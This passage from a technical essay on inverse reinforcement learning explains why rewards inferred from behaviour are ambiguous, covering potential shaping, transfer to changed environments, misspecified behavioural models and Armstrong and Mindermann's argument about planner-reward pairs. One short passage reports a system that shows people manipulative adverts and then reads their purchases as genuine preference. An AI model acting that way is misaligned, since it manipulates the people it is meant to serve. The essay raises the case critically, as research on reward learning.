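Whether a prediction is safe can therefore depend on details of the industry. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki mention a study that set exporters' scrap value to zero and then simulated a 20% fall in the value of the home currency. Setting it to zero does not bias the prediction if firms leaving a foreign market sell only domestic assets. If they also sell foreign subsidiaries, the scrap value depends on the exchange rate and the prediction is biased.

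### Farmland and fertiliser

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same pattern in data on American farmland. Each year the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and the costs depend on how the field was used before. An earlier method assumed that the unobserved costs and benefits of not planting were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared it with a method that doesn't need this assumption because it uses the resale price of land to measure the land's value to the owner. They tested the assumption using these prices and rejected it.

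The researchers first asked how much cropland would increase in the long run if crop returns rose permanently by 10%. Both methods gave an elasticity of 0.57, so each 1% rise in returns increases cropland by about 0.57%. This agreement follows from the theory, because the researchers observe crop returns and raising them by 10% is like adding a known amount to the payoffs. It is therefore not independent evidence that either set of payoffs is right.

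They then simulated a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year restores nutrients and reduces the need for fertiliser, so they raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. The method with the zero assumption predicted that cropland would increase by 32%, while the method using land prices predicted a fall of 16%. Under the zero assumption, planting appeared to cost an average of $722 per acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year, so the estimated benefit of a fallow year was negative and the tax became a subsidy. With land prices, the costs were $1,229 and $1,119, so a fallow year saved money. The land-price estimates depend on the assumption that resale prices reflect what land is worth to its owners, but they use evidence in place of an arbitrary zero.

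### Predicting behaviour and measuring welfare

A model can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how much a change would help or harm people. Suppose everything in the commute came to matter twice as much, while the commuter's tendency to make mistakes stayed the same. Under Boltzmann rationality, both women would then change trains on 72% of mornings, but the value of the best trip would fall from −4.52 to −9.04 for the time-saver and stay at 0 for the other woman. The two women's rewards therefore give the same prediction of behaviour here but different answers for the loss in welfare.

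Known additive changes are safe for both purposes, according to Kalouptsidi and colleagues. If a ticket discount added 0.3 to the reward for boarding the train to the interchange, the value of the best trip would rise by 0.3 for either woman.

### When a normalisation is harmless

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, extends this reasoning to economic models in general. He groups unknowns that are interchangeable under all of a model's assumptions, and defines a normalisation as a rule that picks one representative from each group. He proves that such a rule never changes which answers to a question are consistent with the data. If the answer varies within a group, any precision a normalisation appears to add comes from the choice of representative.

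Percentages are especially risky because they depend on where zero is. Gao gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. In the commute, the direct train is about 11% worse than changing trains for the time-saver (−5 against −4.52). For the other woman, the comparison is −0.48 against 0, so the percentage is undefined.

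Ratios of preference weights are usually safer. Transport researchers often estimate the value of time, which is the ratio of the weight travellers give to time to the weight they give to money. Doubling both weights leaves this ratio unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds the condition that travel times and prices must be unrelated to the unobserved influences on people's choices.

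Gao stresses that an answer can be the same throughout each group and still not be identified, because the data may leave it open for other reasons. He recommends that researchers state which unknowns are interchangeable, check whether the answer varies among them and, if it does, report that it depends on the normalisation. They must do this with the original model, because the normalised one omits the alternatives. He also advises asking about observable quantities where possible, such as how often people choose each option.

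Normalisations that seem equally harmless can affect estimation differently. Suppose an analyst describes commuters by how much they dislike travel time and how much they dislike the direct train, and fixes the scale by setting the weight on time to 1. No rescaling can then represent a commuter who does not care about time at all. A commuter who cares about time only slightly would need a very large weight on the direct train, and the limits analysts often place on such weights to make estimation better behaved would exclude her too. Gao instead fixes the length of the weight vector, which can represent both commuters.

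## Uses for which the choice of reward changes the answer

Every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same predictions about known additive changes. But these rewards are usually not guaranteed to produce the same plan in a changed environment. The plan may depend on a value that the behaviour never tested, or a difference between rewards that was only notational may become a real difference in goals.

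### A value that no observation tested

The man's walks on path A show only that $w \geq -1$, where $w$ is what stepping on the flowerbed costs him. Suppose that a gate closes, so that path A takes five steps instead of two, and a robot now has to choose a path on his behalf. The returns are

$$G_A = 10 - 5 = 5, \qquad G_B = 10 - 3 - w = 7 - w.$$

Path A is better if $w$ is above 2 and path B is better if it is below 2. The robot's reward has $w = 0$, which is what the L1 penalty returned, so path B appears to be worth 7 and the robot walks through the flowerbed. If $w$ is really 50, that walk has a return of −43, and the regret is

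$$5 - (-43) = 48.$$

The same inferred reward led to no regret in the old garden. Now the robot's regret is $w - 2$ for any true $w$ above 2, with no upper limit unless $w$ has one. If the robot had kept to path A, its regret would have been at most 3 under any reward consistent with his walks.

Maximum margin, with $w$ capped at 50, would have kept the robot off the flowers. But the rule favours strong motives, which can be just as harmful. If path A took 40 steps, the rule would still select it, and a man who didn't care about flowers would lose 37.

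Noise in the man's behaviour gives only limited information about $w$. With $w = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational walker would take path B about once in $10^{22}$ walks. After 1,000 walks without a lapse, an observer who knew $\beta$ could be 95% confident that $w$ is at least 4.8 or so. That would settle the five-step case, but it would not distinguish a $w$ of 5 from a $w$ of 50. Mistakes are less informative about strong dislikes than mild ones because people almost never make the mistakes they would most regret.

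### A difference in notation that becomes real

A woman at a junction can take corridor $a_1$ to room $x$ or corridor $a_2$ to room $y$, and she then stays in that room for good. She likes the windows in $a_1$, so taking it has a reward of 1. Everything else has a reward of 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. She prefers $a_1$ because it gives a total discounted reward of 1, compared with 0 for $a_2$.

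Now apply potential shaping, with a potential of 10 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere. (Rewards continue in the rooms for ever, so the potential there does not have to be zero.) Each reward gains 0.9 times the potential of the next state and loses the potential of the present one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{corridor } a_1: &\quad 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 1\\
\text{corridor } a_2: &\quad 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9\\
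\text{each step in } x: &\quad 0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0\\
\text{each step in } y: &\quad 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1
\end{aligned}$$

A reward of −1 at every step has a discounted total of $-1/(1 - 0.9) = -10$. Discounted one more step, back to the junction, that is −9, so corridor $a_2$ is worth $9 - 9 = 0$, as before. The shaped reward describes a woman who loves corridor $a_2$ and dislikes room $y$, by amounts that cancel. She behaves like the first woman. Under either noisy model, with $\beta = 1$ or $\alpha = 1$, both take $a_1$ 73% of the time.

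Suppose an engineer stores the shaped reward as a table with one number for each state and action, and builders then swap the rooms, so that $a_1$ leads to $y$ and $a_2$ leads to $x$. The stored table gives

$$a_1:\ 1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8, \qquad a_2:\ 9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 9.$$

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ before the swap | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ before the swap | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ after the swap | 1 | −8 |
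| $a_2$ after the swap | 0 | 9 |

The woman still prefers the corridor with windows, but a planner using the table would choose the other one. The regret is only 1 because her preference is slight. A larger potential would make the planner choose wrongly even if her preference were stronger.

The mistake comes from the 9 for corridor $a_2$, which is a credit for arriving at $y$ but stays in the table after the corridor stops leading there. If the table had a separate entry for each next state, the credit would apply to whichever corridor led to $y$. Corridor $a_1$ would then be worth $1 + 9 - 9 = 1$ and $a_2$ would be worth 0. Shaping in this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But the observer never saw $a_1$ lead to $y$, so that entry cannot be inferred from the data.

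There is a simple formula for the error when the transitions change in one state to which the agent never returns. Apart from a shift that is equal for all actions, the stored reward misjudges each action by

$$\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')]\big).$$

This gives $0.9 \times (0 - 10) = -9$ for $a_1$ and $+9$ for $a_2$. Behaviour in the old building puts no limit on $\Phi$, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

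### How wrong the reward can be after a change

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result, Theorem 4.2 in their paper, for rewards that may depend on the next state. Let $\tau_1$ be the old transition probabilities, $\tau_2$ the new ones and $R_1$ the true reward. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. Then there is a reward $R_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R_2(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R_1(s,a,S')] \quad \text{everywhere},$$

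$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[R_2(s,a,S')] = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \neq \tau_2(s,a).$$

The first line makes $R_2$ a redistribution of $R_1$, so the two rewards have the same Q-function in the old environment and produce the same behaviour there. The second line allows the average reward in the new environment to take any value for each action whose consequences have changed.

The proof treats each changed action separately. The unknowns are the rewards for its possible next states, which must satisfy two linear equations, one for each average. The two sets of probabilities differ and each adds up to one, so neither is a multiple of the other. The equations therefore always have a solution.

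The commute makes this concrete. The train to the interchange has a true reward of −2, and the chance of catching the connection falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If $u$ is the reward when she catches it and $v$ the reward when she misses it, the equations are

$$0.8u + 0.2v = -2, \qquad 0.5u + 0.5v = L.$$

For $L = 10$ the solution is $u = -10$ and $v = 30$. For $L = -11$ it is $u = 4$ and $v = -26$. Both rewards fit the commuter's behaviour on the old timetable perfectly. On the new timetable, the first makes changing trains worth 6.4 and the second makes it worth −14.6, compared with −5 for the direct train. The true value of changing is −5.6.

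The result covers any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including optimal and noisy policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a different environment. One of their examples is a robot that learns in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's. If the two environments also have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

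The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters when the change is small. If the chance of catching the connection had fallen only to 0.79, an average of 10 would require rewards of −242 and 958. An analyst who knew that all rewards lay between −6 and 6 would know that this change moved the average by at most $0.01 \times 12 = 0.12$. The theorem also shows only that bad reward functions exist, and a particular method may not return one. If it does, that reward function will fit the old behaviour as well as the true one does.

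A more basic objection is that the problem may come from an overly flexible way of writing rewards down, since the argument needs rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues discuss this dependence. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change anything, and the Q-function determines the reward uniquely.

Restricting rewards to functions of state and action doesn't remove the ambiguity, as the corridors show, since every reward there had that form. Behaviour reveals less than the Q-function. In deterministic environments, any potential shaping can still be written as a state-action reward. In stochastic environments, a maximum-entropy agent's policy still leaves one free number per state in the reward.

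Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state also means assuming something about the person. A designer who writes a reward function can always avoid this dependence by adding states, such as one for the moment when the train doors close in front of the commuter. An observer may have no data on those states. An observer who leaves them out assumes that the commuter minds the doors closing only because of the time she loses.

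### Two environments or two discount factors

In each of these cases the observer watched one person in one environment. An observer who also watched the woman after the builders swapped the rooms would know much more. Let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be the rewards per step in the two rooms. A reward that continues for ever is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ times its size when seen from the junction. Noisy choices reveal how much better $a_1$ is than $a_2$, which we can call $d$ before the swap and $d'$ after it:

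$$R(a_1) - R(a_2) + 9(r_x - r_y) = d,$$

$$R(a_1) - R(a_2) - 9(r_x - r_y) = d'.$$

The woman who likes windows has $d = d' = 1$. Adding the equations gives $R(a_1) - R(a_2) = 1$, and subtracting them gives $r_x = r_y$. Under the shaped reward, $d'$ would be −17, so she would take $a_1$ on about one in 24 million trips instead of 73% of them. Watching her a few times after the swap would be enough to rule out the shaped reward.

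Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-entropy agents. In their formula for the rewards that fit a policy, the value of each state can be chosen freely. If two policies come from the same reward in different environments, the formula must give the same reward in both for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, which are the state values in the two environments. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere.

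The exact condition is that the pair of environments must be *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma}\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde{w}(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only if at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ is constant. (Here $w$ is a function of the state, not the cost of the flowers.) The two versions of the building narrowly fail this test. The woman leaves the junction at once and never returns, so her choices never compare the rewards at the junction with those in the rooms. One could add one constant to both corridors and a different one to both rooms. This is harmless until someone puts a bench at the junction and she can choose to wait there.

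A difference in patience can have the same effect as a change in the building. Suppose a second woman has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, so that the rooms count as much as the corridors instead of nine times as much. If she likes windows, she still prefers $a_1$ by 1. If the shaped reward were the true one, she would prefer $a_2$ by 7, because the unpleasant room would matter much less to her. Cao and colleagues show that any two different discount factors are enough in problems where the state and action are single numbers, the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic.

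They also tested the idea numerically on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Starting from six random points, they fitted a reward to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

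The two environments must differ enough that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the observer's estimate of the second woman's preference is off by 0.1. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the resulting error in $R(a_1) - R(a_2)$ is about 0.11. If they are 0.9 and 0.89, the error is about 1, as large as the preference itself.

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows each environment, each discount factor, the entropy weight and both full policies, and that the same reward produced both policies. Two people rarely share a reward exactly, and an observer usually has to infer their discount factors from their choices too. Observing one person before and after a change in environment is more promising. When the railway alters the timetable, the maximum-entropy time-saver goes from changing trains on 75% of mornings to 51%, while the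 woman who dislikes the direct train stays at 75%. An observer could tell them apart after about 50 mornings, provided that nothing else in their lives changed at the same time. If no reward fits both periods, the observer learns that one of the assumptions is false.

### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh go further and let the observer choose the environments. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer can set any transition probabilities. Their algorithm then recovers the reward to any desired precision, up to scale and an added constant.

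The algorithm first finds the best and worst states by pairing states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Staying shows that the current state is at least as good as the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The algorithm then places every other state on the scale between worst and best. In each state, the agent can either stay for certain or accept a gamble that moves it permanently to the worst state with probability $p$ or to the best with probability $1-p$. The experimenter raises $p$ when the agent gambles and lowers it when the agent stays, until the two options are about equally good.

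The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, about 21 environments are enough, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Something similar would work in the garden. If path A takes $n$ steps, the man takes it only if $10 - n \geq 7 - w$, or $w \geq n - 3$. An observer who knew that $w$ was between −1 and 63 could start with a path of 34 steps, which tests whether $w$ is at least 31. Each later path could be chosen to halve the remaining range, so six walks would determine $w$ to within one step.

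Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an experimenter could influence the environment so freely. They therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a limited list of environments, such as the mazes that a psychologist can make by adding walls to a grid. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may also value a square $y$ on the way, but it would take the same route if it didn't. A maze in which the agent goes out of its way to reach $y$ shows that it does value $y$. Another maze shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ is four, which gives some information about how much it values each.

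The algorithm scores each maze by the smallest volume of candidate rewards that any result from it could remove, then picks the maze with the highest score. If the best possible strategy needs $n$ environments to remove a certain volume of candidates, this greedy rule removes nearly that volume using $n$ times a logarithmic factor.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Inference from a single maze did badly. Across 100 random mazes and ten strengths of the L1 penalty, even the best combination gave an error of more than 5 on some square. Choosing a series of mazes greedily was effective at identifying the rewards, but the method requires the agent to behave optimally in every new maze as soon as it enters.

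### Rewards that depend only on the state

Researchers can restrict the reward instead of adding observations. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out most shaping, which would make the reward depend on the action too. In a deterministic environment, shaping remains possible only if the potential $\Phi$ is equal at any two states that the agent can reach from the same state in one step.

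Cao and colleagues call such states linked, along with any states joined by a chain of these connections. If all the states are linked, $\Phi$ must be constant, and a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The same holds with random transitions if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Otherwise some ambiguity may remain.

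*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to exploit this. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy, and trains the policy to fool the classifier. The classifier's score for a transition must have the form

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

in the hope that $g$ will capture the reward and $h$ will absorb the shaping. Kang works out what this achieves. When the learned policy matches the expert's and the classifier can do no better than guess, the score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer could have calculated directly from how often the expert chose each action. Separating the reward from the shaping then takes four conditions:

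- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The transitions are deterministic.
- The states are suitably connected, and the data cover them.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium.

Kang shows that the ambiguity returns if any one of these fails. Cao and colleagues add that the original paper did not say exactly what the agent's actions must be able to do, and that on some readings its condition is too weak. For example, in an environment with only one action, the states may be connected in the required way, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward.

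The restriction can also produce a unique answer that is wrong. In the corridors, rooms $x$ and $y$ are linked, so a state-only model excludes the misleading potential of 10 at $y$. But it also excludes the woman's true reward, which belongs to a corridor, not a room. To fit her preference of 1 for $a_1$, the model's reward for room $x$ must be 1/9 per step higher than for room $y$. After the builders swap the rooms, the model predicts that she will take $a_1$ on 27% of trips, but she will actually take it on 73%. A planner using the model would choose the wrong corridor, as it did with the shaped table.

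Data can sometimes expose such an error. Cao and colleagues show that a policy is compatible with a state-only reward only if a system of equations has a solution, and the system usually has many more equations than unknowns. The corridors involve only one choice, so any preference between them is compatible with a state-only reward. Even with the restriction, we would learn nothing about the flowers from an optimal walker who never steps on them.

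### Choosing environments and feedback together

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several environments with four kinds of feedback. A teacher can demonstrate a task, compare two routes, correct a route or stop a robot partway. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as contact with lava, and the weights are the same in every environment.

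They first prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. Each piece of feedback compares the features of two possible routes. If every route in a garden avoids the flowerbed, no comparison between them can involve $w$. More generally, if a second environment allows comparisons that are not combinations of those in the first, some wrong reward passes every test in the first but fails in the second.

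Their method lists all the constraints on the weights that the available feedback could supply. It repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new constraints, and afterwards picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. They tried it on small grid worlds and on grids with lava, generating 50 layouts of each and setting ten aside for testing. On the unseen layouts, the learned reward led to zero regret in the grid worlds with every kind of feedback, and close to zero with lava. The same number of randomly chosen queries left more regret in every case.

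The selected feedback came from only about 4 to 12 layouts on average. Random selection used slightly more layouts and still did worse, so variety alone was not enough. When the layouts contained lava, random comparisons were less useful than random emergency stops, because two routes picked at random seldom differ in whether they touch lava, whereas people stop a robot when it is about to touch it.

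The teacher in these experiments already knows the true reward and uses it to choose informative feedback. This suits someone who knows what she wants and needs to convey it efficiently, but an observer trying to discover what a stranger wants cannot choose feedback this way. The feedback also contained no mistakes, and the test layouts came from the same generator as the training ones. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

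### Observing people where the stakes are highest

These results suggest that the ambiguity can be resolved, but doing so depends on observing the right choices. The robot in the garden only needs to know whether $w$ is above 2, not the rest of the man's reward. It could learn this by watching him choose once when path A is five steps long, but then it could copy him without inferring a reward at all.

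A harder test, such as the 12-step path A that would show $w \geq 9$, is more useful because it settles what the robot should do for every length up to 12. But his choice at 12 steps leaves open what he would do at 40. The most extreme choices a planner may face are the least likely to have been tested, because people seldom face them, and creating them on purpose can do the very damage the planner is supposed to avoid. In the search with six walks, a man with $w = 50$ would trample the flowers each time the alternative was too long, which would happen at least twice. Nobody could run that experiment with patients or pedestrians in place of flowers.

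Choices that involve small risks partly solve this problem. Suppose path B misses the flowerbed nine times in ten, so its return averages $7 - 0.1w$. A man who still prefers the five-step path A must have $w \geq 20$, and he can show this without harming any flowers. Drivers and doctors make such choices every day. The inference depends on the assumption that people weigh small probabilities as they do in the model.

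An emergency stop is even safer, since a person can halt a robot at the edge of a real or simulated flowerbed. But someone has to put the flowerbed in the simulation. Larian and colleagues start from a fixed list of features, and Amin and Singh from a fixed set of states. If flowers are missing from the list, no choice of environments will reveal that the man cares about them.

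## When the link between values and behaviour is itself unknown

We can infer $w \geq -1$ from the man's walks on path A only if he plans well. If he plans badly, he might love trampling flowers and still take path A, perhaps because he never thinks his routes through. An observer who doesn't know how he plans must infer both his reward and the process that turns it into behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a *planner*. A planner $p$ plays the same role as the behavioural model $f$, but with all of one person's biases and mistakes built in. The observer sees a policy $\pi$ and looks for a *planner-reward pair* $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. Very different pairs fit the walks on path A:

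| Planner | Reward | What the man would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best path | 10 for the goal, −1 per step, −50 for the flowers | He wants to reach the goal and spare the flowers |
| Takes the worst path | The negative of that reward | He wants to trample the flowers and gets it wrong every time |
| Takes path A whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He likes doing whatever he does |
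| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He dislikes everything he does |

The planner that ignores the reward fits the man's walks whatever the reward is, so the observer cannot rule out any reward function. Watching him in more gardens no longer helps. If he chose a 12-step path A, that would no longer prove he minds the flowers, because a man who takes path A whatever the reward would choose it too. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

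Acting cautiously gives little protection. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, from choosing an action worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1, and no other rule does better.

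### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists who face many explanations for the same data often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has five steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
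2. Short programs also turn the policy into the last three pairs in the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. For example, "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" is a short instruction.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
4. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so every pair that fits has an opposite that also fits and is about equally complex.
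5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support but acknowledge they haven't proved. They argue that a realistic planner would have to get the size of every human bias right. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person's opinion may change with the wording of the question, so any particular verdict adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

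Step 4 causes trouble even if the conjecture is false. If the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only slightly longer. A Bayesian who halved a pair's prior probability for every extra bit of program would still give a pair about 1,000 times the prior probability of one ten bits longer. But which of the two pairs is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which has nothing to do with the man. A robot that settled on the opposite pair and planned well for that reward would walk through the flowers, with a regret of 51.

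The choice of pair also matters when a system can influence the person it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. This conclusion follows if the pair has a rational planner, but a pair whose planner has been misled by the adverts also fits the same purchases.

### Objections and replies

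The most basic objection is that one could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair has a one-symbol name and all other pairs take pages to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict their claims to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, but to design a language that favours the right pair, the designer would already have to know a good deal about what people want.

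Another objection is that some degenerate pairs waste computing time. A planner that compares the immediate rewards of all actions has to compute the policy's output separately for each action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a short extra instruction can make the planner detect this kind of reward and run the policy directly. The planner that ignores the reward doesn't have this problem.

One could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But a mixed pair could still pass if its planner ignored the reward in half of all situations and, in the other half, followed a reward for doing whatever the person does. The rule also allows the opposite of the reasonable pair, because reversing the signs adds almost no complexity to either part.

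A more promising idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet by her opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and believe from his confident play that he will. She calls either way, but her calculations differ. If she wants the money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good; if she wants Bob to win, she estimates her chances from his manner and calls if they are poor. Anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which she wanted, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really represented her probability of winning. For a human brain, someone would first have to establish what the signals mean.

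Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake. One such assumption is that people are roughly rational, which rules out the man who fails at everything he attempts. The argument therefore still allows inference from behaviour, as long as somebody supplies assumptions about the planner or the reward. It is uncertain how accurate those assumptions have to be.

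### Inference with the wrong model

Suppose an observer assumes the behavioural model $f$, but the person's behaviour really comes from a different model $g$. The observer then finds a reward $\hat{R}$ for which

$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R^*).$$

The feasible set contains all such rewards. It contains the true reward $R^*$ only if $f(R^*) = g(R^*)$, so a wrong model can exclude it.

This can happen even if the observer confuses the two standard noisy models. Suppose the time-saving commuter is Boltzmann-rational and changes trains on 62% of mornings, but the observer assumes maximum entropy with $\alpha = 1$. In his model, two equally good onward lines add a bonus of about 0.62 to the value of changing trains. Her behaviour shows an overall advantage of only 0.48 for changing, so he concludes that the direct train is better by 0.14 without the bonus.

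Every reward in his feasible set implies this. The true reward is not in the set, because under his model she would change trains on 75% of mornings if she had that reward. If he checked his advice against the whole set, he would find that the direct train is best under every reward in it, but its regret under the true reward is 0.48. Checking advice against a whole feasible set offers no guarantee if the set comes from the wrong model.

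Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the assumed model of behaviour is right, because with unrestricted rewards, both noisy models can fit any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. Skalse and Abate report that researchers have found measurable differences between human behaviour and behaviour simulated with the standard models, and argue that better models can reduce such errors but will almost never remove them.

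### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model are harmless. They use two standards. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. If a model meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it tolerates data from $g$ exactly when

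$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every reward } R,$$

where $t$ changes each reward only in ways that the standard counts as harmless. In other words, the person must behave as the model predicts for some equivalent reward.

Exact optimality is not robust to any error, even by the looser standard. This model represents behaviour as a list of the optimal actions, so any other model that produces such lists must get the list wrong for some reward. Boltzmann rationality is much more robust, because an observer who assumes it will infer the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action some of the time and takes the best ones most often.

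Suppose the commuter takes the better route except on one morning in ten, when she tosses a coin to choose. She then changes trains on 95% of mornings. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ identifies her best route correctly, but infers a shortfall of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for the direct train instead of the true 0.48. If the railway offered a discount worth 1 on the direct train, he would still advise her to change trains, with a regret of 0.52. Known additive changes like this discount were safe when the behavioural model was correct, but not when the noise has a different source.

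By the stricter standard, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$, and maximum entropy only to a wrong value of $\alpha$. These errors only rescale the inferred rewards, but the scale can still matter when someone compares those rewards with a known amount. An observer who assumed $\beta = 2$ for the 62% commuter would infer a shortfall of 0.24, and so would wrongly send her to the direct train for a discount worth 0.3.

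### How small errors can become large

Neither noisy model tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, by either standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how large the resulting errors can be, using a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models in almost any environment.

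Suppose, for example, that a woman can take a loan with a reward of 890 now and −1,000 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.89, so the loan is worth 0 to her, and under either noisy model she takes it half the time. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 looks for rewards that make the loan worth 0 at that factor, such as 0 and 0, or 900 and −1,000. If someone later plans for her with the correct factor, the second pair makes the loan look worth $900 - 890 = 10$. Rewards of 9,000 and −10,000 fit equally well and make it look worth 100.

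If the observer used a discount factor of 0.9 both to infer the reward and to plan, his errors could cancel. For a Boltzmann-rational person in an unchanged environment, planning with the same wrong factor selects the actions she takes most often. The errors may no longer cancel if someone corrects the factor or changes the options.

Errors in the assumed transition probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* describes a grid with slippery ground, where trying to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right, which also averages 1. Both give −1 on average for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where every move goes as planned,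 the first favours moving right and the second moving left. An observer who didn't realise that the ground was slippery could easily infer the opposite of what the person would want on dry ground.

The same paper proves that small errors in the observed policy can also lead to the largest possible distance between rewards. This is partly because the distance ignores scale. A Boltzmann-rational commuter who prefers changing trains by 0.01 changes on 50.25% of mornings, and one who prefers the direct train by 0.01 changes on 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance is 1, but confusing them loses only 0.01 of reward. This result seems less worrying than the others if people's preferences are strong enough to matter, although the proof also covers rewards that shaping makes large overall.

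All of these are worst-case results. If the loan's observer knew that no reward was larger than 10 in size, the error would be at most 0.1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* suggests that restricting the possible rewards might give better guarantees, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. Skalse and Abate describe an encouraging study by Chan and colleagues, who simulated people with many of the biases known to psychologists. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

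### People whose plans change

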